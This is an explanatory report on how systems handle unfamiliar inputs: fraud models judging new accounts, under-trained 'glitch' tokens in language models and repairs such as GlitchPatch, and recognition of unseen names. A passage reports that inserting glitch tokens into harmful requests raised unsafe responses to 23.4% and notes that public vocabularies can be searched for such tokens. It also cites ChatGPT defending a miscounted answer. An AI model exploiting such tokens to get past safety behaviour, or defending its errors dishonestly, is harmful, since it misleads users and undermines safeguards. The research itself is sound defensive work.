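Newness is much more useful when combined with other evidence. The *odds* of fraud are the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them. A new account multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, and an established account multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. Suppose a payment also has a warning sign 20 times as common in fraud, such as a burst of failed attempts just before it. For a new account, the odds rise from 0.002 to 0.12, a probability of about 11%.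 For an established account, the probability is about 2%. A bank that reviews everything above 5% would therefore reasonably review the new customer's payment and let the other through.

Real fraud rates can be much lower than 0.2%. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, handled about 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), banks accept fraud reports for 0.0056% of transfers, which would be about 330,000 a month. If new accounts made up the same shares of fraudulent and honest transfers as in the example, only about one in 6,000 of their transfers would be fraudulent. The true rate is higher because some victims never report the fraud, but it would have to be many times higher to justify refusing a transfer because the account is new. Larroche notes the same problem in network security, where even a low false-alarm rate can make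 real attacks hard to find among the false alarms. Overlooking this problem is usually called the *base rate fallacy*.

### What a fraud model learns about old customers

A supervised fraud model learns from payments that the bank has labelled as fraudulent or honest. If the input includes the card or account number, the model can get a high test score by memorising which numbers were linked to fraud.

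Fraudulent payments come in clusters. In the data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase used in *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), 353 users or other entities accounted for 813 fraudulent payments. If a shuffled split puts one of a card's frauds in the training file and another in the test file, the model only has to recognise the card to catch the second. This helps very little in live use, because Coinbase usually blocks an entity after confirming a fraud, so later frauds tend to come from entities with no confirmed fraud.

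The winners of the 2019 IEEE-CIS fraud-detection competition, which attracted 6,381 teams, found a way to use customers' histories without memorising the customers. The data covered online card payments from the payments company Vesta, about 3.5% of them fraudulent, and had no customer ID column. NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud* explains how the winning team built a customer ID from a card code, an address code and a column called D1, which holds a number of days.

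The team subtracted D1 from the day of the payment. If D1 counts the days since the card's first payment, this gives the same starting day for every payment on that card. For example, a payment on day 100 with a D1 of 10 and one on day 115 with a D1 of 25 both give day 90. Two customers who share a card code and an address code will usually have different starting days, so the three values together come close to identifying one customer.

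The team then left this ID out of the model's inputs to avoid overfitting, and used it only to group payments and calculate figures for each group, such as the customer's average payment. A tree can't learn anything about a customer number that is absent from its training data, but an average payment of 40 means much the same for a new customer as for an old one. In the team's own validation, adding these figures raised the AUC from 0.9363 to 0.9472.

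The team also checked whether its earlier features would stay predictive over time. It trained a separate model on each of 242 features using the first month of data, tested each model on the last month, and dropped 19 features whose models did no better than chance. A column of memorised identities would probably fail this test, because many of the customers would have changed by the last month.

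NVIDIA gives no separate score for new customers, so it is unclear how much they gained. New customers were also easier to judge in the competition than in practice, because entrants received the whole test file at once. The winners replaced each prediction with the average of all predictions for that customer, including those for later payments. A live system has to judge a new customer's first payment before there is a second. The customer's average payment is then the current payment, and the standard deviation is undefined, so the software records it as missing and the tree sends it down a default branch.

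Tan and colleagues' results from Coinbase show how much fraud detection can depend on a user's payment history. They compared a CatBoost model, which uses summaries of each user's past, with a language model that reads up to 15 of the user's recent payments. In 5,877 of the 16,140 payments sampled (36%), the user had no earlier payment on record. Over the whole sample, the best version of the language model, used alone, caught 7.6 percentage points less of the stolen money than CatBoost. On payments where the user had at least one earlier payment on record, it caught 9.9 points more. It must therefore have done worse than CatBoost on first payments, where it had nothing to compare the payment with.

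Tan and colleagues suggest that CatBoost's summaries may work as a broad rule that users with longer histories are safer, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, the model rates new users as riskier than established ones even when they behave the same way.

Mistakes about newcomers are also hard to correct. If a system lets a fraudulent payment through, the victim usually complains and the bank learns of the mistake, but if it blocks an honest payment, nobody finds out what would have happened. The customer also misses the successful payment that would have started a good record. New videos in a recommender system have the same problem. The missing feedback is one reason reliable counts of wrongly refused customers are scarce.

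*ChequeMark*, by researchers at the Royal Bank of Canada, tests what happens to fraud detection when the share of new accounts rises. It covers cheques that businesses deposit after hours. The bank makes the money available on the next business day, although a domestic cheque can take five business days to clear. The researchers' system combines the scores of XGBoost, an isolation forest and a graph model. They created artificial data for 17,093 business clients and tested the system on 3,418 clients, 88 of them fraudsters. In a second test, they raised the share of clients with accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7%.

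The results for this second test look like a small win for the combination. Its F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of frauds caught, was 83.77%, compared with 82.77% for XGBoost alone. (The second figure comes from the paper's summary. Its results table has 82.72%, which fits the other numbers.) Each system flagged 103 clients:

| System | Frauds caught, ordinary test | Frauds caught, more new accounts |
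|---|---|---|
| Combination | 83 of 88 | 80 of 88 |
| XGBoost alone | 83 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| Isolation forest alone | 14 of 88 | 21 of 88 |

The combination caught only one more fraudster, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The data are also artificial, and Xu and colleagues warn that tree models may simply learn the rules that generated the data. Almost 80% of the clients in the second test still had older accounts, and there are no separate results for the new ones. The isolation forest caught more fraud when there were more new accounts, but 82 of its 103 flags were wrong.

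If a client's history is missing, the service described in the paper fills in zeros by default and calculates a score anyway. This keeps the system running, but a long-standing client whose records fail to load could look like one that has never made a deposit.

### Judging a newcomer by its connections

A new account has no history of its own, but its first payment connects it to someone who may have one. Graph models use these connections by treating customers, merchants and accounts as points, or *nodes*, and payments as links between them.

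Some graph models can't represent new nodes because they store a separate embedding for each known one. In *DeepTrax*, Bruss, Khazane and colleagues (2019) built such embeddings for merchants at the American bank Capital One. Their method moves two merchants' embeddings closer together if the same customers pay both within a short time. As a result, KFC ended up near Taco Bell, and the major airlines near one another. But a new merchant has no embedding, and one version of the method also dropped every merchant with fewer than 50 transactions a day.

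*Fast Multiplex Graph Association Rules for Link Prediction* (2022) points out that standard methods for predicting new links also can't score a node that was not in the existing graph, because they calculate their scores from that graph. The paper's own method can predict that a known node will connect to a new one, but not that two new nodes will connect to each other. The second case matters in fraud detection because a new account can send money to another new account.

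*GraphSAGE*, the graph model in ChequeMark, calculates an embedding for each node from that node's features and its neighbours':

new embedding = ReLU(W × [own numbers, summary of neighbours' numbers]).

W is a grid of weights that all nodes share, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training has already set W, so the model can apply the formula to a node that appeared a minute ago. Applying the formula twice brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.

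ChequeMark summarises the neighbours by their maximum, average and sum. Suppose the only feature it summarises is the share of an account's past cheques that bounced, and a new client receives cheques from three accounts with shares of 0, 0 and 0.3. The maximum is 0.3, the average is 0.1 and the sum is 0.3, which gives the model some evidence about the new client.

If the new client has no connections yet, the average over its connections is 0/0, which graph software commonly replaces with zeros. A client with three perfectly reliable senders also has a summary of 0, 0 and 0. Unless another input distinguishes the two, the model treats the new client as well connected and safe. If the engineers had first rescaled the numbers so that zero meant average, the new client would count as average instead. The default value therefore decides the result, as default routing does for an unseen category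 in a tree.

Review sites avoid part of this problem because a new reviewer's first review links them to a business in the graph. Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues (2020) used this link in *DFraud³* to detect fake reviewers on Yelp. Their model uses the text of the first review, its rating, and the other reviews of the same business. They report a 13% gain in accuracy over the best earlier method.

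A first review can still lead the model to suspect an honest customer or trust a fraudster. A new review is more likely to be fake if the business has often attracted fake reviews, so an honest customer who first reviews such a business starts out under suspicion. Fraudsters can mislead the model by starting with genuine reviews. On Yelp, 1,319 of the 2,121 fraudsters who mixed genuine and fake reviews had begun with genuine ones.

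### Starting again with a clean record

A system that treats newcomers leniently makes the opposite error, because it gives people with bad records a reason to return under a new identity. Suppose merchant 8804, with a fraud rate of 12%, closes its account and reopens as 8842. A model that uses target encoding replaces the 12% with the overall average of 3.3%. A good merchant such as 8801 would gain nothing by doing this, since its rate would rise from 0.5% to 3.3%. Merchants with the worst histories gain the most from a new number, so new merchants as a group will tend to be riskier than average. If the bank then raises its default score to match, honest new merchants will also be scored as riskier.

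Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people are repeatedly paired at random and can either cooperate or cheat, and anyone can change names freely. Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a reputation. This discourages cheating, because a cheat who changes names is treated as a newcomer again.

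Suppose an online seller can gain €300 by taking the money for an order and never sending the goods. New sellers earn €50 a month less than established ones because buyers trust them less. If this penalty lasts two months, a seller who cheats and starts again as a newcomer still comes out €200 ahead. If it lasts six months, starting again costs €300, which cancels the gain from cheating. But the system can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so each honest newcomer also loses €300. If 95 of every 100 newcomers are honest, they lose €28,500 between them.

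Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no stable arrangement, including any that treats newcomers well, achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a good record. The proof assumes a large population, free name changes and occasional mistakes, such as accidental cheating.

Their result explains why some suspicion of new accounts can be rational even if nearly all of them are honest, but it does not justify any particular level of suspicion. An anomaly detector's penalty depends on the size of the training file, not on how much a fraudster would gain by starting again.

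Patient fraudsters can also wait until they are no longer treated as newcomers and then cheat, as the Yelp reviewers did. Xu and colleagues chose their 18-month threshold partly because some fraudsters spend months or years building a good credit record before committing fraud. A waiting period makes this kind of fraud take more time and effort but doesn't prevent it.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to treat newcomers better. A site could charge an entry fee, which would make each new name expensive but also keep out honest people who can't afford it. Or a trusted organisation could issue each person one free name that can never be replaced. A bad record would then stay with its owner, and a name without a record would belong to a real newcomer.

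Brazil's payment rules come close to the second option. Before a Pix transfer, the payer's bank can look up the age of the receiving account, its number of recent payments and any fraud markers from other banks. Since September 2025, a bank can also attach a fraud marker to a client's tax number, which stays the same if the client opens another account. The marker lasts five years, and the bank that set it must refuse Pix payments to and from the client, except refunds.

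A permanent identity makes mistakes more serious because an honest person with a false marker can't start again either. In September 2026, Brazil's central bank gave clients the right to contest a marker and receive a decision within seven days. It also made the bank that sets a marker responsible for it.

Fraudsters can still get around a permanent number by using someone else's. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which criminals moved R$863,000 from five victims through *mules*, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. The first four mules forwarded the money within two to four minutes, and it later spread to about twenty more accounts. In the researchers' simulation of Pix, a fraud ring that loses a mule takes another from a reserve, so the payer's bank again has to judge an account with no fraud markers.

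## What do language models do with vocabulary tokens they barely saw in training?

A language model can go wrong on a token that is in its vocabulary but whose embedding barely changed during training. A merchant number that causes trouble in a fraud model doesn't cause the same trouble in a chatbot. When a customer types "merchant 8842", a program called a *tokenizer* splits the text into pieces that are in the vocabulary, perhaps "88" and "42", and the language model has a trained embedding for each piece.

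A vocabulary entry that a model barely saw in training is called an *under-trained token*. A *glitch token* is an entry that the model can't reliably repeat, spell or otherwise handle. Under-training is a common cause of glitches but not the only one, and published counts differ greatly depending on which kind of token the researchers counted.

### How a string gets a token of its own

Most language models split text into tokens using *byte-pair encoding*. Before training the model, engineers run a program over a sample of text to build the vocabulary. The program starts with single bytes (a plain English letter is one byte), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and merges them into a new token, which it adds to the vocabulary. It repeats this, treating the new token as a single unit, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257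 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 merged pairs and one special marker. To tokenise new text, the software applies the same merges in the same order until none applies.

GPT-4's vocabulary includes the token " davidjl", with a leading space. Willison suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that it comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum about counting. The program that built the vocabulary may have formed "david" early because the name is common, then joined "j" to "l", and finally joined "david" to "jl" because they appeared together so often in the forum.

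The tokenizer's merges depend only on the text sample used to build it, which is usually much smaller than the text that later trains the model. If engineers leave the counting forum out of the training text, " davidjl", a username from that forum, stays in the vocabulary but its embedding gets almost no training. The model can handle a username too rare to get its own token, such as "davidqx", better than " davidjl", because the tokenizer splits it into pieces that are common in other text.

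A string can be common in the training text and still have an unused token. Land and Bartolo give the example of "TheNitrome" in GPT-2, a leftover from building the longer token "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name occurs, so the embedding for "TheNitrome" gets no training. The shorter token is used only when someone types "TheNitrome" alone.

A single document can be enough to create such entries. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, are public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens to their origin. Several came from one document with an extremely long variable name, and others, in Swiss German, came from a list of solutions to a word game.

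Text can still be unknown to StarCoder2's tokenizer, because its vocabulary lacks one of the bytes that valid text can contain. The tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. This is default routing, as in decision trees, though the end-of-document marker is a strange default.

### From a strange username to a systematic search

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. It reported a set of tokens, including the Reddit username " SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically. GPT-3 sometimes insulted the user, and it gave different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should always produce the same one. A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traced other strange tokens, such as "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable", to the code behind online shops.

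Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed that the glitch tokens had the embeddings closest to the average of all embeddings. Land and Bartolo wanted a method that would work on any model with public weights. They first checked the tokenizer by converting each token to text and tokenising that text again. If this gave a different token, no ordinary input could produce the original. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this check.

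They then looked for embeddings that training had left alone. If a model has separate input and output tables, a short input row is suspicious, because unused rows stay near their starting values or shrink. If it shares one table, they used the tendency of unused rows to drift together. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, giving a vector *u*, and measured each token's distance from it:

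distance = 1 − (W_i · u) / (|W_i| |u|).

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. In the earlier example, the two unused rows were at (−4, −5) and (−5, −4), so their average is (−4.5, −4.5). Each row is at a distance of about 0.006 from that average. A row at (3, −1) is at a distance of 1.45, which is too far to raise suspicion.

Finally, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token almost certain to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. They could check the whole method on OLMo because its training data is public. The embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing only the 993 most suspicious of OLMo's 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 175, over 90% of the 191 confirmed by testing them all.

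Several models in their study share a tokenizer but not training data, which helps to separate the causes:

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo | GPT-NeoX, with additions | 178 of 993 |

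GPT-NeoX had very few under-trained tokens, and OLMo had about 18 times as many with nearly the same vocabulary. (The paper gives OLMo's count as 178 in one place and 175 in its discussion of the check.) The difference is strong evidence that a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model matters more than the vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

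Across all models, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. They recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while the vocabulary is still easy to change. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to the counts used to build the vocabulary.

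Other researchers started from behaviour instead of training history. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length, and called it a glitch token if a model failed any of the three. They reported 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 in three vocabularies, or 4.3%. (Their introduction attributes the count to the repetition test alone, while their description of the method uses all three.)

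Glitch tokens also tend to have similar embeddings. The detection tool GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings, picks out tight clusters and tests those first. This took 73% fewer queries to the model than testing every token. Nearly all the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens, with a precision of up to 99.44%, but on average it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

GlitchProber, also from 2024, detects glitch tokens by their effects inside the model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these effects are unusual attention patterns and unusual values in the middle layers. After detecting the tokens, GlitchProber corrects the values as the model runs.

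### Is one token in six really faulty?

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the repetition, spelling and length tests on every token in ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 22,026 of 128,256 tokens (17.17%) failed at least one test. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model from Alibaba, had the lowest failure rate of the ten, at 11.86%.

These figures are far above Land and Bartolo's. They confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, only 0.43% of a vocabulary of the same size. Part of the gap comes from their method, which tests only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and so can't report more than that. Most of it comes from the definition, since a wrong letter count doesn't show that a token was missing from training.

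The length test is the easiest to question. A model receives each token as a single number, so it can't count the letters and must have learned how the token is spelled. Chatbots also miscount letters in ordinary words. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word and then defends its answer.

Tang and colleagues anticipated the objection and recounted their results with fewer tests. These are the shares of the vocabulary that fail, calculated from their counts:

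| Model | Any of the three tests | Repetition or spelling | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.4% | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9% | 9.5% | 6.8% |

Dropping the length test removes about a quarter of the glitch tokens in the smaller Llama model and a fifth in Qwen. Tang and colleagues argue that most length failures are specific to the token, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the test. That argument is weak because many tokens are short, and a model that counts badly could pass on those and fail on longer ones.

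The two Llama models are a better check because they share a vocabulary. The larger one has 56% fewer tokens that fail only the length test, but just 14% fewer that fail repetition. Because the length-only failures drop so much in the more capable model, they probably have more to do with the model's ability to count than with any fault in the tokens.

A model may fail to repeat a token for reasons other than undertraining. Land and Bartolo found that models often return a word without its leading space, and that a model with a strong bias towards English may translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Both would count as failures in a test that requires an exact match, as Tang and colleagues' did.

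Another result in *GlitchPatch* suggests that models do learn something about most of these tokens. Before trying to repair a token, Tang and colleagues tested the model on it with twelve further questions. For almost all the Qwen tokens that had a possible replacement, the model passed at least one question without the repair, although some questions were multiple-choice and could be passed by luck.

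Llama's 17% is therefore best read as the share of its vocabulary on which the model fails at least one small exercise. Under-trained tokens are probably a small part of that share. The test conditions were also hard. Qwen had to answer without its usual reasoning step, in which it might have spelled a word out before counting.

### Why removing a token can break others

Tang and colleagues tried to fix faulty tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B by deleting the merges that produce them, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Deleting a merge is an obvious fix because the tokenizer then stops one step earlier and gives the model smaller, better-trained pieces.

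Qwen's tokenizer builds the common word "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", which is a glitch token on its own. When the merge that forms "rastructure" was deleted, the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces instead, and Qwen failed a test on the word that it had passed before.

Deleting the merges raised the share of glitch tokens in both models, from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen. In Llama, it fixed 37% of the glitch tokens and broke 10% of the normal ones, but because there are nearly five times as many normal tokens, it fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Deleting merges further back broke even more normal tokens, and no single depth worked best for both models.

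### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer itself. If the output contains the glitch token "rastructure", GlitchPatch replaces it with normal tokens that spell the same string, such as "ra" and "structure". The word "infrastructure" has its own token, which isn't on the list of glitch tokens, so GlitchPatch leaves it unchanged.

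The work lies in choosing the replacement, because a string can have dozens of possible splits and the best one differs from token to token. For each glitch token, the software considers every way to spell it with normal tokens from the whole vocabulary. It gives each split a quick score:

J = Σ f(piece) + 0.5 × Σ f(neighbouring pair) + 0.02 × (added tokens).

Here *f* is the share of three short trial questions that the model fails on that piece or pair. The eight splits with the lowest scores go on to fuller tests. A split must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length question, and then gets a usefulness score from the twelve questions mentioned above:

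U = (questions fixed) / 12 − 2 × (questions broken) / (questions passed originally) − 0.02 × (added tokens) / 8.

Suppose the model originally passed 4 of the 12 questions. A two-token split that fixes 6 of the others and breaks none scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.0025, or about 0.50. Breaking one of the original 4 would subtract another 0.5, enough to cancel the six repairs and bring the score just below zero. The software takes the best split that scores above 0.05, tests it on four new questions, and keeps the original token if the model fails any of them.

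Over ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average. Tang and colleagues compared it with three methods that change the inside of the model:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Values in the middle layers | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings of glitch tokens | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.73% | 713 |
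| GlitchPatch | The input tokens | 85.10% | 0 |

The software broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to act on them. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of the almost 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies.

The search matters a great deal. When Tang and colleagues split every glitch token into single characters or bytes, they fixed only about half of them, even with no limit on length. Familiar pieces are apparently not enough if that arrangement of them was rare in training. Restricting the search to the pieces the tokenizer had used to build the string lowered Qwen's repair rate from 87.5% to 73.8%.

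One weakness of the 85% result is that GlitchPatch chooses replacements by how well they work on repetition, spelling and length tasks, and the final test uses the same three tasks with different wording. Splitting a string into shorter pieces should also make it easier to spell and measure, whether or not its original token was faulty.

Two other tests are more independent. In one, five models had to answer a question about a named thing, copy a whole sentence, and complete code, with a glitch token in each task. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. The other test measured how well models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in ordinary prose. After the repair, the prediction error on the same 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average.

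Operators need little compute to run the method. Building the list took about 20 minutes to two hours on eight GPUs, and the method slowed the average response by less than 0.1%. Operators have to rebuild the list whenever the model or tokenizer changes. The method can't repair about 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens because no other tokens spell the same text.

### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

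Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one report for each model. Only the GPT-5 report clearly describes a glitch token.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 returned a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The meanings are close, so the model had evidently learned something about the token, but it couldn't reproduce the text.

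Finke found candidate tokens without access to GPT-5's weights by using those of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI had released with the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. About 936 of its embeddings were very short, as Land and Bartolo's method would predict for unused tokens, but nearly all of these were reserved markers and bytes that normal text never contains. The odd tokens, including Chinese gambling and pornography phrases, had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short ones would have missed them.

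Finke then asked several models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. GPT-5 and related models recognised some but failed on many others. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always translated them correctly, so the failures came from the tokens rather than the phrases.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". Models can get stuck repeating themselves for many reasons, and the title doesn't connect the loop to a particular vocabulary entry.

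Despite its title, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different fault from those caused by tokens barely seen in training. When given the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else, Claude Opus 5 often invented the missing text, including messages that a user might have written. Hruss thinks the model was completing a prompt that looked unfinished.

Later tests support this. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes more than 1,300 requests to the model, many consisting only of punctuation. Three dashes, which mark a dividing line in a common text format, often led the model to write an essay or short story. So did two hash signs, which mark a heading. One or two dashes did not, and neither did the code for a dividing line on a web page.

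With no other instructions, three dashes produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With an added instruction that the model was chatting with a user, they produced one in 0 of 24. That instruction would not change an untrained embedding. Dashes and hash signs are also among the most common symbols in the text that language models learn from, so under-training is a very unlikely cause of this behavior.

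### What harm do glitch tokens do?

An ordinary user can run into this fault by typing a product name. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of website icons. Written as one word, it is a glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. When they wrote it as "fort awesome", the model described the icon library. Li and colleagues report a similar case with an older OpenAI model. It gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome, but started discussing curry when they removed one space from the question.

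Errors like these are hard to notice because the answer is fluent and the name looks correct on the screen. A developer who asks about "fortawesome" could waste some time, and a program that passes the name to a database could look up the wrong thing. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens per model and found that 70.7% caused at least one error in the three tasks about named things, copying and code, though they had built those tasks around the tokens.

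Glitch tokens have very little effect on everyday questions. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.9% of the test items contained one. They were more common in programming than in the other subjects, appearing in 7.6% of the items. GlitchPatch changed the input for 489 items, but the result changed for just seven, improving for five and getting worse for two. Evidently, a model can usually answer a question without handling every token in it properly.

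More worryingly, when Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, 23.4% of the responses were unsafe. With GlitchPatch switched on, the figure fell to 6.1%. The requests were worded identically in both cases, so the difference came from how the software tokenised them. Another AI model judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample.

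All of this harm occurred in tests. The first-hand reports from real chatbots describe misread usernames, a mistranslated word and some insults. Most of these were found by people looking for them, and no report describes a financial loss or an injury caused by a glitch token. Accidental cases could easily go unrecorded, since a user who gets a wrong answer has little reason to suspect the tokenizer. Deliberate misuse is easier to imagine, because anyone can search a public vocabulary for likely glitch tokens and try them on a model that uses it.

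## How do text models tell a name they know from one they do not?

A new name rarely causes the same trouble as a glitch token, because the tokenizer splits it into pieces with well-trained embeddings. "Michael Batkin" becomes a very common first name and a few ordinary fragments. The model looks up embeddings for these pieces rather than for the whole name, so no lookup fails and nothing in the software flags the name as new. If the model treats Batkin differently from the basketball player Michael Jordan, it must have learned to do so from how the pieces combine.

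### Labelling names in text

Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs for *named entity recognition*, which means finding the names in a text and labelling each one as a person, place or organisation. A program can use the name itself, which may be on a list from its training data or have a typical feature, such as a capital letter or a common ending. It can also use the surrounding words. A reader who has never seen the name "Kestrel Lane" can still tell that it refers to a person in "Kestrel Lane resigned on Monday" and a street in "She lives on Kestrel Lane".

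Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, measured how much three programs of that time depended on familiar names. They used seven collections of English text, from newspaper articles to tweets, and called a name unseen if it did not appear in the training text. The share of unseen names ranged from 35% in one set of news articles to 93% in a small set of tweets.

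On F1, the measure from the cheque-fraud test, the programs averaged 76.7 for seen names and 53.8 for unseen ones, a gap of about 23 points. But the paper also lists a gap for each program, and these (21.8, 29.4 and 35.7 points) average 29. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, though all the figures show lower scores for unseen names.

The program with the smallest gap, SENNA, represented words by embeddings trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, which probably helped it relate new names to familiar ones. Augenstein and colleagues also tried a method that only memorised the names in the training data. Its scores predicted well which texts the real programs would do badly on, which suggests that those programs also relied heavily on memorised names. What they had learned about how names look could also fail on other kinds of text. Training on newspaper text led to a score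 of 0 on a set of broadcast transcripts in which every name was in lower case.

A familiar name can be harder to label than a new one. *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models* (2020) reports this in CoNLL, a standard collection of news stories, for names that had a different label in the training data. If every "Jordan" in training is a country, a model is biased against labeling the basketball player as a person, a bias it wouldn't have with a new name. The paper also found that embeddings trained beforehand on other text greatly improved results on unseen names.

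Language models take that approach much further, because they train on an enormous amount of text before anyone trains them to label names. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight open models to repeat a sentence with the labels written into it. On CoNLL, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 93.85, slightly above the 93.64 of the best older program in the comparison. On biomedical text, the best language model was 4 points behind a specialised program.

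Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the models had just memorised pairs such as "Paris" and "place". They replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as A, B, C and D, and concluded that memorised pairs could not explain the models' ability. We can learn little about new names from this test, because the names stayed the same. A model that has read about Paris thousands of times can work out that it is a place, and then write B if told that B stands for places.

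### Swapping the names in a task

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the names in a set of texts but kept the task the same. They prepared 12 questions on each of 100 texts about well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, then made ten versions of every text with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the logic intact, so parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. The models had to answer from the text alone, so they didn't need to have heard of anyone in it.

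One question asks how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented place, and the founding of a "Stability Council". The text gives the years as 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9.

All nine models in the study did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the swap, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, the most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made 78% more errors.

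When a model got one of these reasoning questions wrong on an invented text, its answer matched the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar material must therefore have helped in some less direct way than by letting the models recall facts about the real subject instead of reading the text, though the experiment does not identify how.

New names may not be responsible for the whole drop, because the main test also changed the numbers. Tighidet and colleagues separated the two for three models, using 400 questions whose answers stayed the same in every version:

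| Model | Original text | New numbers only | New names only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25% | 57.65% | 54.47% | 53.65% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50% | 73.75% | 73.17% | 71.70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.50% | 82.05% | 84.77% | 82.55% |

New names lowered the accuracy of all three models, but only the first drop, of 3.8 points, is too large to put down to chance. New numbers lowered Qwen's accuracy more than new names did. The evidence that unfamiliar names alone make a text harder to reason about is therefore much weaker than the evidence that replacing everything does.

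Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the original names occurred in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think and found no clear relationship between those counts and how much the swap hurt performance. If familiarity with names were the main cause, the swap should have hurt most on texts full of very common names. Invented names could also be harder to process because a tokenizer would probably split "Velanthor" into more pieces than "France".

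Letting a model reason at length did not close the gap between real and invented texts. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the real texts and 12.6 points on the invented ones.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Scores like these can't show whether a model has an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They worked mainly with the 2-billion-parameter version and repeated parts of the study on the 9-billion version and Llama 3.1 8B.

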